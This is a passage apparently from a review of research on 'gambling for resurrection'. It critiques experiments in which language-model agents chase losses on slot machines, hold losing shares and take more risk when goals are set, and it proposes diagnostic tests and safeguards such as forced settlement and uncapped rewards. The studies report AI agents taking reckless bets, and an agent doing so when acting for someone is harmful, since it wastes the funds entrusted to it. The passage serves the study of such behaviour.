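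Lee and colleagues also tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions to the prompt: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximize the reward, a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 1,600 games with fixed bets and 1,600 with chosen bets. The last two columns of the table cover only the games with chosen bets.

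| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Placed a first bet | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 88.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 86.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |

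Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets, but the comparison exaggerates how much its attitude to risk changed. With bets fixed at $10, a player needs at least ten losses to lose $100, and the chance of losing ten bets in a row is only 2.8%. The models played between two and nine rounds on average in these games, so most of them stopped long before they could go bankrupt. A player who chooses her own stakes can bet all $100 in the first round, with a 70% chance of losing it.

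Prospect theory, using the 1992 estimates with probability weighting and counting gains and losses from the initial $100, predicts that an agent playing this machine will refuse every stake while it is level. But if it is down to $50, it will take a $25 bet that offers a 30% chance of getting exactly back to $100, because under these estimates the bet is only about 84% as bad as stopping.

The language models mostly gambled from the start, when they had no loss to recover. They were no more likely to bet again after a first loss than to place a first bet, even though the figure for betting again counts only games in which the model had already chosen to bet. (Gemini's figure for betting again is especially low because its first bet often ended the game.) Something other than a loss must have led the models to bet. They may have done what the prompt seemed to expect, since it told them they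 were playing a slot machine at a casino. Three quarters of the prompts also left out the payout, the chance of winning or both, so the model could not work out that the bets were bad.

Bankruptcy can also be a misleading sign of loss chasing. Of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies with chosen bets, 320 came from a single large first bet, which cannot have been an attempt to recover losses. Claude went bankrupt in about a fifth of its games and lost $52 on average across all its games, which implies that it had about $61 left on average when it ended a game voluntarily. Claude therefore often kept playing while losing, but it also often stopped and accepted a substantial loss.

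### A score that rises by itself

To measure loss chasing, Lee and colleagues divided each bet by the player's balance and asked how much this share increased after a loss. If r_t is the share that a model bets in round t, its loss-chasing index is the average of

max(0, (r_{t+1} − r_t) / r_t)

over the losing rounds that were followed by another decision. A rise from 10% to 15% of the balance counts as 0.5, or 50%, while any fall counts as zero.

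A loss shrinks the balance, so the share of it that the model bets can rise even if the dollar amount does not. The table shows examples for a player who starts with $100 and loses her first bet.

| First bet | Next bet | Share of balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 10% to 11.1% | 11% |
| $30 | $30 | 30% to 42.9% | 43% |
| $50 | $30 | 50% to 60% | 20% |
| $30 | $20 | 30% to 28.6% | 0% |

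In the second row, the player repeats her bet and gets a high score. In the third, she cuts her bet by $20 and still counts as chasing her loss. Her remaining money is at greater risk than before, so the score measures something important, but it does not show whether she decided to bet more. For this reason, Lee and colleagues describe the index as a measure of exposure to risk after a loss.

When models chose their own bets, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss, compared with 10% in the games with $10 bets. Repeating a $10 bet would produce a rise of about 10%, because the loss shrinks the balance. This effect grows with the size of the bet, so subtracting 10% from the 58% would not fully correct for it. Models that chose their bets staked about 19 percentage points more of their balance than models with fixed bets, which suggests an average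 of around 30%. Repeating a bet of that size after a loss raises the share by 43%. Much of the 58% rise could therefore come from models that did not raise their bets.

The share of the balance that the models bet also rose by 28% after a single win. A shrinking balance cannot explain this rise, because a win increases the balance and repeating the same bet would lower the share. The models must have bet more dollars after at least some wins. A loss domain would not explain these larger bets, which resemble the house-money effect in people. The models may therefore have responded more strongly to wins than to losses, once the automatic effect of the changing balance is removed.

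Counting every fall as zero creates another bias, because it makes random variation look like a response. Suppose a model bets either 10% or 20% of its balance, chosen at random each round. A quarter of the time it goes from 10% to 20%, which counts as a rise of 100%, and the opposite change counts as zero. Its average score is 25% after both losses and wins, even though its bets don't depend on either. A better measure of loss chasing would count falls as well as rises, and report bets in dollars alongside their share of the balance.

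### Freedom to choose the next bet

In the main experiment, models could choose bets of up to $100, whereas fixed bets were always $10. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which both kinds of game had the same maximum bet. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini had to bet the maximum each time in the fixed games and could bet any amount up to it in the others. The table shows the three models' average bankruptcy rates when the prompt contained all five additions.

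| Maximum bet | Always the maximum | Any amount up to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose smaller bets, largely because they kept playing. When GPT-4o-mini had to bet $70, it bet in only 36% of games and never bet again after losing. When it could choose the amount, it bet about $21 at a time, played in every game, and always bet again after its first loss.

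Gemini is a better test because it played every game under both rules at the $70 maximum. It went bankrupt in 20% of the games with fixed bets and in 62% of the games where it chose its bets. It played about three rounds per game and staked $188 in total with fixed bets, compared with six rounds and $282 with chosen bets. When Lee and colleagues compared games at the same total staked, across all three models, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. However, they chose these totals after running the games, and most of the gaps at the lowest total were small.

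The prompt strongly affected how often the models went bankrupt. With none of the five additions, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule. In the main experiment, across four models that chose their own bets, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59% with all five. A long prompt about targets, patterns and payouts may have encouraged the models to treat playing as their task.

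Another experiment with LLaMA separated the freedom to choose a bet from the freedom to change it later.

| Betting rule | Bet again after first loss | Average bet | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 18% | $67.8 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Choose once, up to $70 | 45% | $36.6 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Choose every round, up to $70 | 100% | $30.9 | 15.9 | 85% |
| Choose every round, up to $100 | 100% | $31.1 | 15.1 | 80% |

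LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when it could change its bet every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting leads to bankruptcy because the model can chase losses by choosing a new stake after losing. The results show that LLaMA kept playing after losses. It is less clear whether it was trying to recover them, and the results do not show that it raised its bets, since the average bet was lowest under the rule with the most bankruptcies.

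A model that can change its bet can also lower it. Suppose a model starts with $100 and loses $70. Under the first rule, its next bet would take the remaining $30 and probably ruin it, so it has good reason to stop. Under the third rule, it can bet $5 and keep playing. A player who never stops will eventually go bankrupt on this machine, however small her bets, so LLaMA could have reached 85% just by rarely choosing to stop. To test whether escalation matters, an experimenter could allow one group of models only to lower their bets after a loss and another group only to raise them.

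Lee and colleagues also told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately would maximize expected value. When the models could bet any amount up to $70, this instruction reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction.

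An agent willing to accept poor odds to escape a loss should keep betting after it learns the odds. Gemini and Gemma mostly stopped, which suggests that they had misjudged the game or assumed they were supposed to play. LLaMA often continued, which fits a gamble for resurrection better but could also mean that a small model failed to apply what it had just read. The instruction also came close to telling the models what to do, so it is not a clean test of knowledge. Stating only the payout and the chance of winning had a smaller effect. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that gave both figures had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

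### Goals that move

In a second task, the models could end the game and keep their money or choose among three gambles that each lost 10% of the stake on average. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the safest gamble had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, the middle one had a 25% chance of paying 3.6 times, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of paying nine times. The maximum bet was $10, $30, $50 or $70, and some prompts asked the model to set its own target.

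When the models set their own goal, the average bankruptcy rate across the six models rose from about 19% to 36%. An instruction to maximize the reward made no difference by itself. The effect of a goal varied widely between models. The bankruptcy rate rose by 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for GPT-4.1-mini, 4 for LLaMA and 0.3 for Gemma, though Gemma's increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

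Goals also raised the share of choices that went to the riskiest gamble, from 26–32% to 38–42%. The exact figures are unreliable because many GPT answers hit the length limit before reaching a decision, and the analysis then used the last option mentioned. Among GPT answers that did reach a decision, goals still raised the riskiest gamble's share from about 5% to 20–26%.

If a goal acts as a reference point, a model that has $100 and aims for $150 is $50 behind before it places a bet. But a risk-neutral agent that cares only about reaching $150 would also prefer the riskiest gamble. Suppose it bets $10 at a time until it reaches the target or has nothing left. It succeeds about 25% of the time with the safest gamble and about 53% with the riskiest, because smaller wins require many more bets and each bet loses money on average. The higher share of risky choices is therefore as consistent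 with trying only to reach a target as with a value function that curves over losses.

A goal can also keep the model playing simply because the model follows instructions. If it is told to set a target and act on it, it can hardly set one above its balance and then leave immediately. Every available gamble lost money, so obeying the instruction was itself costly.

Some models also raised their goals during play. Models did this in 25% to 37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it, counting only explicitly stated goals. The four models that Lee and colleagues accessed through their developers' services still raised goals more often with the prompt when an increase counted only if the model had reached its previous goal. A model that sets a higher goal each time it reaches one puts itself behind again, like an agent whose reference point rises with every new best result.

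Letting agents choose their bets had a weaker effect in this task than on the slot machine. With the same maximum bet, it mainly made games longer and did not sharply increase bankruptcy. In games with fixed bets, raising the maximum from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 5.8% to 46.5%, so the amount at stake mattered more than goals or freedom of choice.

### Stated reasons and internal states

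The clearest evidence that a model was trying to get even is what it wrote. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had fallen to $70, mentioned the need to recover its loss, and set a target of $100. Claude, down to $66, set a target of at least $100 by the end. Both models had apparently taken their starting balance of $100 as the reference point. Lee and colleagues searched the models' explanations for phrases about recovering losses and found that five of the six models used them in more games when they could choose their bets.

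Searching for phrases does not separate plans to chase losses from warnings against it. In one game, GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it might be tempted to bet more to recover its losses faster, then pointed out that this could use up its money. The search would count that sentence as loss-chasing language, even though it argues against chasing. Lee and colleagues have not checked their search rules against human judgments. Even when a model clearly states its reason for a bet, that reason may not be what determined the bet.

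For LLaMA and Gemma, whose inner workings are open to inspection, Lee and colleagues also examined the numbers each model computes while reading the prompt. These numbers weakly predicted the share of its balance the model was about to bet. The researchers then averaged the difference in these numbers between bold and cautious bets, after allowing for the balance and the round. Adding this difference to the models' computation made them bet more, and removing it reduced Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. In one run with Gemma, adding the difference had a somewhat stronger effect after a loss than after a win. These results show that something inside the models affects how much they bet, but not that the models represent being behind, since the difference was calculated from bold and cautious bets rather than from losses and gains.

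All six models are small or fairly old, and Lee and colleagues leave the largest models to future work. Experiments with trading agents show that differences between model generations can be large.

### Trading agents that hold on to losing shares

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built a simulated stock market in which every trader was a language model. They used fourteen models, usually with 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares, and traded for 20 periods. Cash earned 5% interest per period. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal probability, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 at the end. A share was therefore worth 14 throughout, and the prompt included this figure.

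Models from the same family could behave very differently. In markets populated by Llama 3.1 70B, prices were typically about 11 units away from the true value of 14, compared with about 0.2 units for the newer Llama 3.3 70B. A current model may therefore not gamble as its predecessors did.

Ouyang and Sui looked for the disposition effect, the habit of selling winners and keeping losers. When the latest share price was above the average price at which an agent had acquired its shares, the agent was 5.0 percentage points more likely to offer more shares for sale than it tried to buy. The gap was 3.9 points after allowing for differences between rounds and between simulations.

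An agent might sell after a gain because it expects the price to fall. Ouyang and Sui adjusted for this using price forecasts they had collected from every agent. The adjustment shrank the gap from 5.0 to 1.6 points in the simpler comparison and from 3.9 to 3.3 in the fuller one, so beliefs explain about two thirds of the effect in the former but only about a sixth in the latter. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant, which Ouyang and Sui take as evidence that past purchase prices influence the agents' decisions.

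The design could also explain the disposition effect. Ouyang and Sui treated the shares that agents received at the start as if the agents had bought them for 14, which was also their true value. An agent that never bought more was "ahead" exactly when shares were overpriced and it should have sold, and "behind" when they were underpriced and it should have kept them. An agent that ignored its purchase price and traded only on true value would therefore show a disposition effect by this measure. Adjusting for forecasts does not fully solve the problem, because an agent can expect the price to stay high for a few periods and still recognize that 17 is too much to pay for a share worth 14.

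Even a genuine disposition effect would be weaker evidence of gambling for resurrection than a decision to raise the stake. A trader who keeps a losing share may believe that it will recover, may not have reconsidered her position, or may be avoiding the discomfort of selling at a loss. Keeping the share also doesn't increase her exposure, whereas doubling her position requires her to act and put new money at risk.

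Holding a losing share may also be a good bet. In this market, a share that had dropped to 12 still paid an average of 0.7 per period, about 5.8% of its price, versus 5% on cash, and would pay 14 at the end, so an agent gave up nothing on average by keeping it. The currency traders who moved their loss limits provided better evidence, because they broke their own plans and holding on was probably a bad bet.

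Ouyang and Sui also gave every agent in a market prompts that encouraged or discouraged particular ways of thinking. When the prompts encouraged loss aversion, the average price fell from about 17 to 14.1, almost exactly the true value. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which loss aversion makes an agent reluctant to start gambling but no bolder in trying to win back losses. Encouraging the disposition effect had no clear influence on prices.

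### Instructions to be loss-averse

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, asked whether trading agents stick with a strategy after it does badly. Their 32 agents traded five American stocks using 2024 prices. Each agent followed either a technical style, based on price movements, or a fundamental style, based on company accounts. Every ten trading days, it saw how both styles had performed and could switch. The researchers repeated the experiment with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat.

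Li and colleagues prompted half of their agents with a loss-averse personality, describing someone who holds losing stocks or buys more of them in the hope of getting even, and who puts off major changes after losses. They gave the other half a personality that cuts losses and ignores purchase prices. In all four models, the first half scored significantly higher for loss aversion. This shows that the models could follow the descriptions, but not how they would have behaved without them.

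Li and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini without personalities and found no difference between two groups of agents. But they had assigned the agents to these groups at random, so one would expect no difference even if every agent were strongly loss-averse.

The loss-aversion score has little to do with being behind. An agent earns points whenever it keeps its style after a ten-day period with a lower return than the one before. An agent that gains 5% and then 3% has made money in both periods, but keeping its style still counts as loss aversion. If it instead loses 8% and then 5%, it earns no points for keeping its style, although it is now much further behind. Keeping the same style also isn't necessarily riskier than switching.

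Another personality, more relevant to gambling for resurrection, instructed the agent to compare its wealth with what it would have earned under the other style and to favour ways of catching up when it was behind. This did not reliably change what the models did. GPT-4o-mini was the only model whose agents switched styles significantly more in line with this personality when they were given it.

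### The frame and the story

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave language models single choices described as gains or losses, as Kahneman and Tversky had done with people. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4, one of which reasoned at length before answering. Each scenario offered a safe option, a medium risk and a high risk with equal average payoffs. In the gain version of one scenario, a sports coach could gain half a point for certain, take a 50% chance of gaining one point, or take a 25% chance of gaining two. The loss version described the same amounts as further losses that the coach could prevent.

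The table gives the share of answers that chose the safe option, with the five models combined.

| Scenario | Described as losses | Described as gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Border dispute, in French | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| Maritime crisis | 24.2% | 54.6% |
| Business merger | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Trade route dispute | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% |

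In the first four rows, the models took more risk when facing losses, as prospect theory predicts. The frame made little difference in the merger and trade dispute scenarios, and in the career scenario all five models instead became more cautious when the description emphasized losses. If the models had learned a general rule about gains and losses, it should have had much the same effect in every scenario.

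The championship scenario produced by far the largest effect, but its two versions differed in more than the frame. The score was level with two minutes left in the gain version, while the team was 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who is 15 points behind will almost certainly lose by playing safe, so he has reason to attack even if losses don't otherwise make him more willing to take risks. However, the options could prevent the loss of at most two more points, so by their stated payoffs none could have saved the match. The models may have ignored those payoffs and answered as a coach normally would.

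In the military scenarios, the models moved from negotiating to matching the other side's actions, and hardly ever chose to escalate. In the maritime crisis, only one of 124 answers in the loss version took the most dangerous option. When facing losses, the models were therefore more willing to take moderate risks, but not desperate ones. Payne's experiments did not measure how much average payoff a model would give up for a chance to avoid a loss, because every option had the same average payoff.

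Payne asked each model each version of the question 25 times. This gives a good estimate of how the model responds to that wording, but it is not like asking 25 different people, and a small change in wording could matter. When Payne presented the border dispute in French, the effect of the frame fell by more than two thirds for GPT-4o and reversed for Gemini.

He also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in purely mathematical form, and reports that the framing effect disappeared. When the choices came with a story, how strongly the frame affected a model had little to do with whether it calculated the average payoffs. The models seem to have responded to what people typically do when a match or a border is at stake. If so, a trading agent that is given its losses only as numbers may behave quite differently from one whose instructions describe a firm fighting for survival.

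## Telling the mechanisms apart and choosing a safeguard

Agents that gamble for different reasons may place identical bets but need different safeguards. To identify the mechanism, an experimenter can change one feature of the situation at a time and see whether the bad bets continue.

The table starts from an agent that is behind and taking bad bets. The last column covers policies that aim for a requested return, such as the Decision Transformer.

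| What changes | Loss-domain preference | Limited liability | Ruin avoidance | Target-seeking | Return-conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same balance, reached by a gain instead of a loss | Fewer bad bets | No change | No change | No change | Fewer bad bets |
| Same payoffs, reference point moved to the present balance | Bad bets mostly stop | No change | No change | No change | No change |
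| Losses beyond the cap count in full | Fewer bad bets | Bad bets stop | No change | No change | No change |
| Nothing special happens at the point of ruin | No change | No change | Bad bets stop | No change | No change |
| Reward follows the final balance, with no target | No change | No change | No change | Bad bets stop | No change |
| One small bet of fixed size | Fewer if far behind | Stop unless a loss could exceed the cap | Continue only if a win delays ruin | Continue only if a win reaches the target | Continue if past records link the bet to the requested return |

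These predictions hold only if everything else stays the same. In the first row, the target has to be a final balance, because a target of "50 more than you started with" would change with the starting balance. In the second row, a return-conditioned policy has to receive the same request before and after the change. A target can also serve as a reference point, so removing it may make an agent with a loss-domain preference gamble less too. If an agent has more than one reason to gamble, removing one may reduce the bad bets without eliminating them.

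### A test on a trading agent

Suppose a company wants to know whether its trading agent, a language model, takes bad bets because it is behind. In some runs the agent starts with 150 and loses 50 on a compulsory coin flip. In others it starts with 50 and wins 50 on the flip, and in the rest it starts with 100 and there is no flip. The agent therefore has 100 in every run when it makes its choice. It can keep the 100 or stake exactly 50 on a bet that has a 48% chance of winning 50 and loses 2 on average. In the prompt, the company tells the agent the odds, that the run ends after this choice, and that its reward depends on its final balance, without mentioning a goal.

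This set-up rules out several explanations. The balance can't fall below 50, so neither a cap on losses nor a point of ruin matters, and there is no target to reach. If the model also takes a requested return as input, the experimenter keeps that number the same in every run. With the 1992 estimates and true probabilities, an agent that measures gains and losses from its opening balance takes the bet when its balance has fallen from 150 and refuses it in the other two cases.

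Suppose the agent takes the bet in 55% of runs after a loss, 20% after a win and 20% when there was no flip, with 400 runs of each kind spread over ten wordings of the prompt. Its wealth is 100 and the odds are the same in every run, and the runs without a flip show how often it bets anyway. The extra 35 percentage points after a loss must therefore come from how it reached 100. If it had bet 55% of the time in all three groups, being behind would not explain its betting.

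An agent that repeats a bet after losing stakes a larger share of its balance without raising the bet, so the experimenter also has to avoid comparing shares across different balances. The test does this by comparing different runs at the same balance of 100, where a stake of 50 is always half. To see whether the agent also raises its stakes, the experimenter could let it choose any amount up to 100 and compare the average amounts staked.

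The test also needs a variation in which the prompt for half of the losing runs adds that the agent has paid the 50 and that a new account now opens with 100. The payoffs stay the same. If the betting rate drops from 55% to about 20%, the agent was probably measuring from its old balance until settling the loss moved its reference point. If the rate stays at 55%, the old reference point may have survived the settlement, or the mention of a loss may lead the model to write like a gambler. Repeating the test with only the numbers would help distinguish these two explanations, since Payne's framing effects disappeared when he removed the story.

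### Settling losses automatically

If the reference point is the problem, forced settlement is the natural remedy. In *The disposition effect in securities trading* (1998), Weber and Camerer had people trade six risky assets and found that they sold winners and kept losers. Selling the shares automatically each period greatly reduced the effect. People could have bought their losing shares back but generally did not, so they can't have been keeping them mainly because they expected the price to recover.

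In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016) tested whether people would use such a device voluntarily. Their 72 participants in Konstanz also traded six assets, each of which rose by 6% or fell by 5% every round. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, but participants did not know it. An asset that had fallen was therefore more likely to be a poor one. On average, the worst asset lost 0.6% per round and the best gained 1.6%.

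One group could only trade by hand. A second group set an upper and a lower price at which the computer would sell. A third group also set both limits but received only a message when the price reached either one.

| Group | Share of chances to sell at a loss that people took | Share of chances to sell at a gain that people took |
|---|---|---|
| Trading by hand | 5.9% | 14.1% |
| Automatic sale | 25.2% | 14.6% |
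| Reminder only | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Reminders made no difference, although people in that group had made the same kind of plan. This is consistent with the currency traders moving their own loss limits. Inertia might explain part of the result, because a person who does nothing after an automatic sale no longer owns the asset. But inertia should also have raised sales at a gain, and those hardly changed.

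Participants in the automatic group could still enter limits that the price would never reach, and 7 of the 22 whose behaviour Fischbacher and colleagues could compare used no limits. A voluntary stop-loss rule therefore protects mainly people who know that they need one. The designer of a trading agent can put the rule in a separate program that the agent cannot change, which would close losing positions and start the next episode from the present balance. But if the agent's memory still contains its old peak, closing the positions alone may not reset its reference point.

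### Making owners pay, and closing banks early

Settlement does little to curb the gambling that limited liability encourages, because the owners of an insolvent bank stand to gain from a gamble whatever reference point they use. The direct remedy is to make them liable for more than their stake. *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* (Salter, Veetil and White) argues for a return to this practice, which was common in the United States before federal deposit insurance. Under double liability, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 might have to pay up to another $100 if the bank failed. Under unlimited liability, shareholders owed all of the unpaid debt.

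Extra liability deters the gamble only if it is large enough. Take the earlier bank with assets of 95, debts of 100 and a gamble that leaves it with 150 (a 10% chance) or 60 (a 90% chance). If the owners are liable for up to 10 more, closing the bank costs them 5 and gambling costs them only 4 on average, so they still gamble. If they are liable for up to 20, gambling costs them 13 on average, while closing still costs 5, so they close the bank. Closing becomes the better choice for them once the liability limit exceeds about 11.

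Some of the best evidence comes from a change in marital property law. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Banks run by these men borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to recognize losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. A banker's wedding date probably has little to do with his plans for lending, so this is better evidence than a comparison of banks that chose their own liability rules.

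The slower recognition of losses and the riskier loans fit gambling for resurrection, but the greater borrowing suggests that limited liability also encouraged risk before anything had gone wrong. Salter and colleagues describe more direct evidence on banks in decline, from a study of 27 California banks that moved from unlimited to double liability between 1909 and 1915. The study found that banks under unlimited liability were less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell. Salter and colleagues also report that owners with extended liability more often closed failing banks voluntarily. But extended liability did not prevent the mass failures of the early 1930s, and Salter and colleagues concede that it cannot stop shocks from outside the banking system.

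Supervisors can instead close or restrict a bank while its owners still have something to lose. In the earlier example, the owners preferred the gamble whenever their stake was below 5, so a rule that closes banks only once their capital reaches zero would act too late. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 called for early intervention in undercapitalized banks. Salter and colleagues say that regulators ignored this requirement just before and during the 2008 crisis, when it might have made a difference. The law's effect is also hard to isolate. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks reduced their debts by similar amounts in two periods with very different rules, and suggest that economic forces beyond regulation led them to do it.

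The end of government rescues for savings and loans, or thrifts, gives clearer evidence that incentives matter. Sharma compared thrifts owned by shareholders with thrifts owned by their depositors. Shareholders lost their investment if a thrift closed, while insured depositors got their money back either way. After the government stopped assisting failed thrifts in 1989, the shareholder-owned ones moved towards safer assets and the depositor-owned ones barely changed. Sharma estimates that with continued assistance, shareholder-owned thrifts would have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities. Since both groups faced the same economy and new laws, an industry-wide change is a less likely explanation.

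### Agents with a budget

Jarne Ornia and colleagues examine remedies for an agent that stops when its budget runs out. A larger penalty for the worst outcome fails because the agent never counts a loss beyond its budget.

They propose raising the reward for a safe alternative instead. They prove that designers can always steer the agent away from a bad outcome this way if some other action shares no possible outcome with the risky one. For their AI assistant with a budget of 10, asking for more detail is the only action that leaves the user neutral, so the designers can raise the reward for a neutral user. In the last round, that reward has to rise from 1 to more than 9 before the assistant stops giving the very detailed answer. But the assistant then also stops giving the moderate answer, which was best for the user, and asks for more detail when there is no time left to use the reply.

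Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that if the assistant could not ask for more detail, designers could no longer rule out a very dissatisfied user at low budgets. The numbers do allow one exception, in which designers reward the assistant for leaving the user mildly dissatisfied, though few would want to do that. Only the moderate answer can have that result, so with a budget of 10, any reward above zero for it would make the assistant choose the moderate answer in the last round.

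Where the designers control the reward, a simpler remedy is to remove the cap. If the training program records the full −100 even though the conversation has ended, the moderate answer again has the highest average reward, so the assistant gives it. This is equivalent to unlimited liability for bank owners.

The other proposal is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by being stopped. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the extra rounds needed are roughly proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by the difference in survival chances between the safe and risky actions. Ten rounds were enough for an agent to avoid the golden coin, with its 50% risk of ruin, but the assistant needed 100 to 200 to avoid a 5% risk. A gamble with a 0.1% chance of ruin could require thousands, so this remedy is weakest against rare catastrophes. It also fails near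 the end of any fixed period, unless the designers keep moving the end back.

The evidence for both remedies consists of proofs and small computed examples. The informal coin test on language models is consistent with the claim about longer planning, but it did not include changes to the reward.

### Policies that chase a requested return

A return-conditioned policy needs a different fix because, after every loss, the program running it raises the return still needed. In the earlier example, the model that lost 9 through bad luck would have played safe if the program had kept that number at 1 instead of raising it to 10.

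Designers could therefore forbid any increase in the request after a loss, and cap it at the average return that some action in the records achieves. The first rule alone is not enough, because a request for 10 at the start would already produce the gamble. A lucky win causes the opposite problem. After a gain of 9, subtracting it as usual would turn a request for 1 into −8, and the model might start to imitate episodes that lost money.

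### Penalties and resets that backfire

For an agent that seeks a target, designers can reward partial recovery, so that ending 20 short is better than ending 100 short. Adding a heavy penalty for failure instead can make matters worse. Suppose an agent will fail unless it takes a long shot with a 5% chance of success. With a fixed penalty of P for failing, taking the long shot lowers the expected penalty by 0.05P, so a heavier penalty makes the agent accept worse bets. The same penalty would deter an agent that would otherwise succeed from taking a gamble with a 5% risk of failure.

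Chen's agent in a declining environment, for example, gambles near ruin only if the penalty is heavy enough. Extra resources help only if they outlast the decline. With 17 units the agent plays safe, but that step uses up 16 of them, and with 1 unit left it gambles again. A penalty that grows with the size of the loss is less likely to backfire, because it gives even a doomed agent a reason not to lose more.

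Resets can backfire too. If an agent measures its losses from an old balance, a fresh start removes its motive to win them back. But if a program restores a trading agent's balance to 100 whenever it reaches zero, an agent with 10 left would rather lose the 10 than double it. Government rescues can have a similar effect on banks. Sharma cites a theoretical result that assistance encourages prudence if regulators rescue banks hit by economy-wide shocks and close those whose managers made bad decisions, but finds that the thrifts' insurer often made no such distinction. Designers of artificial agents can avoid the problem by counting the whole loss against the episode in which it occurred before starting the next episode with new money.
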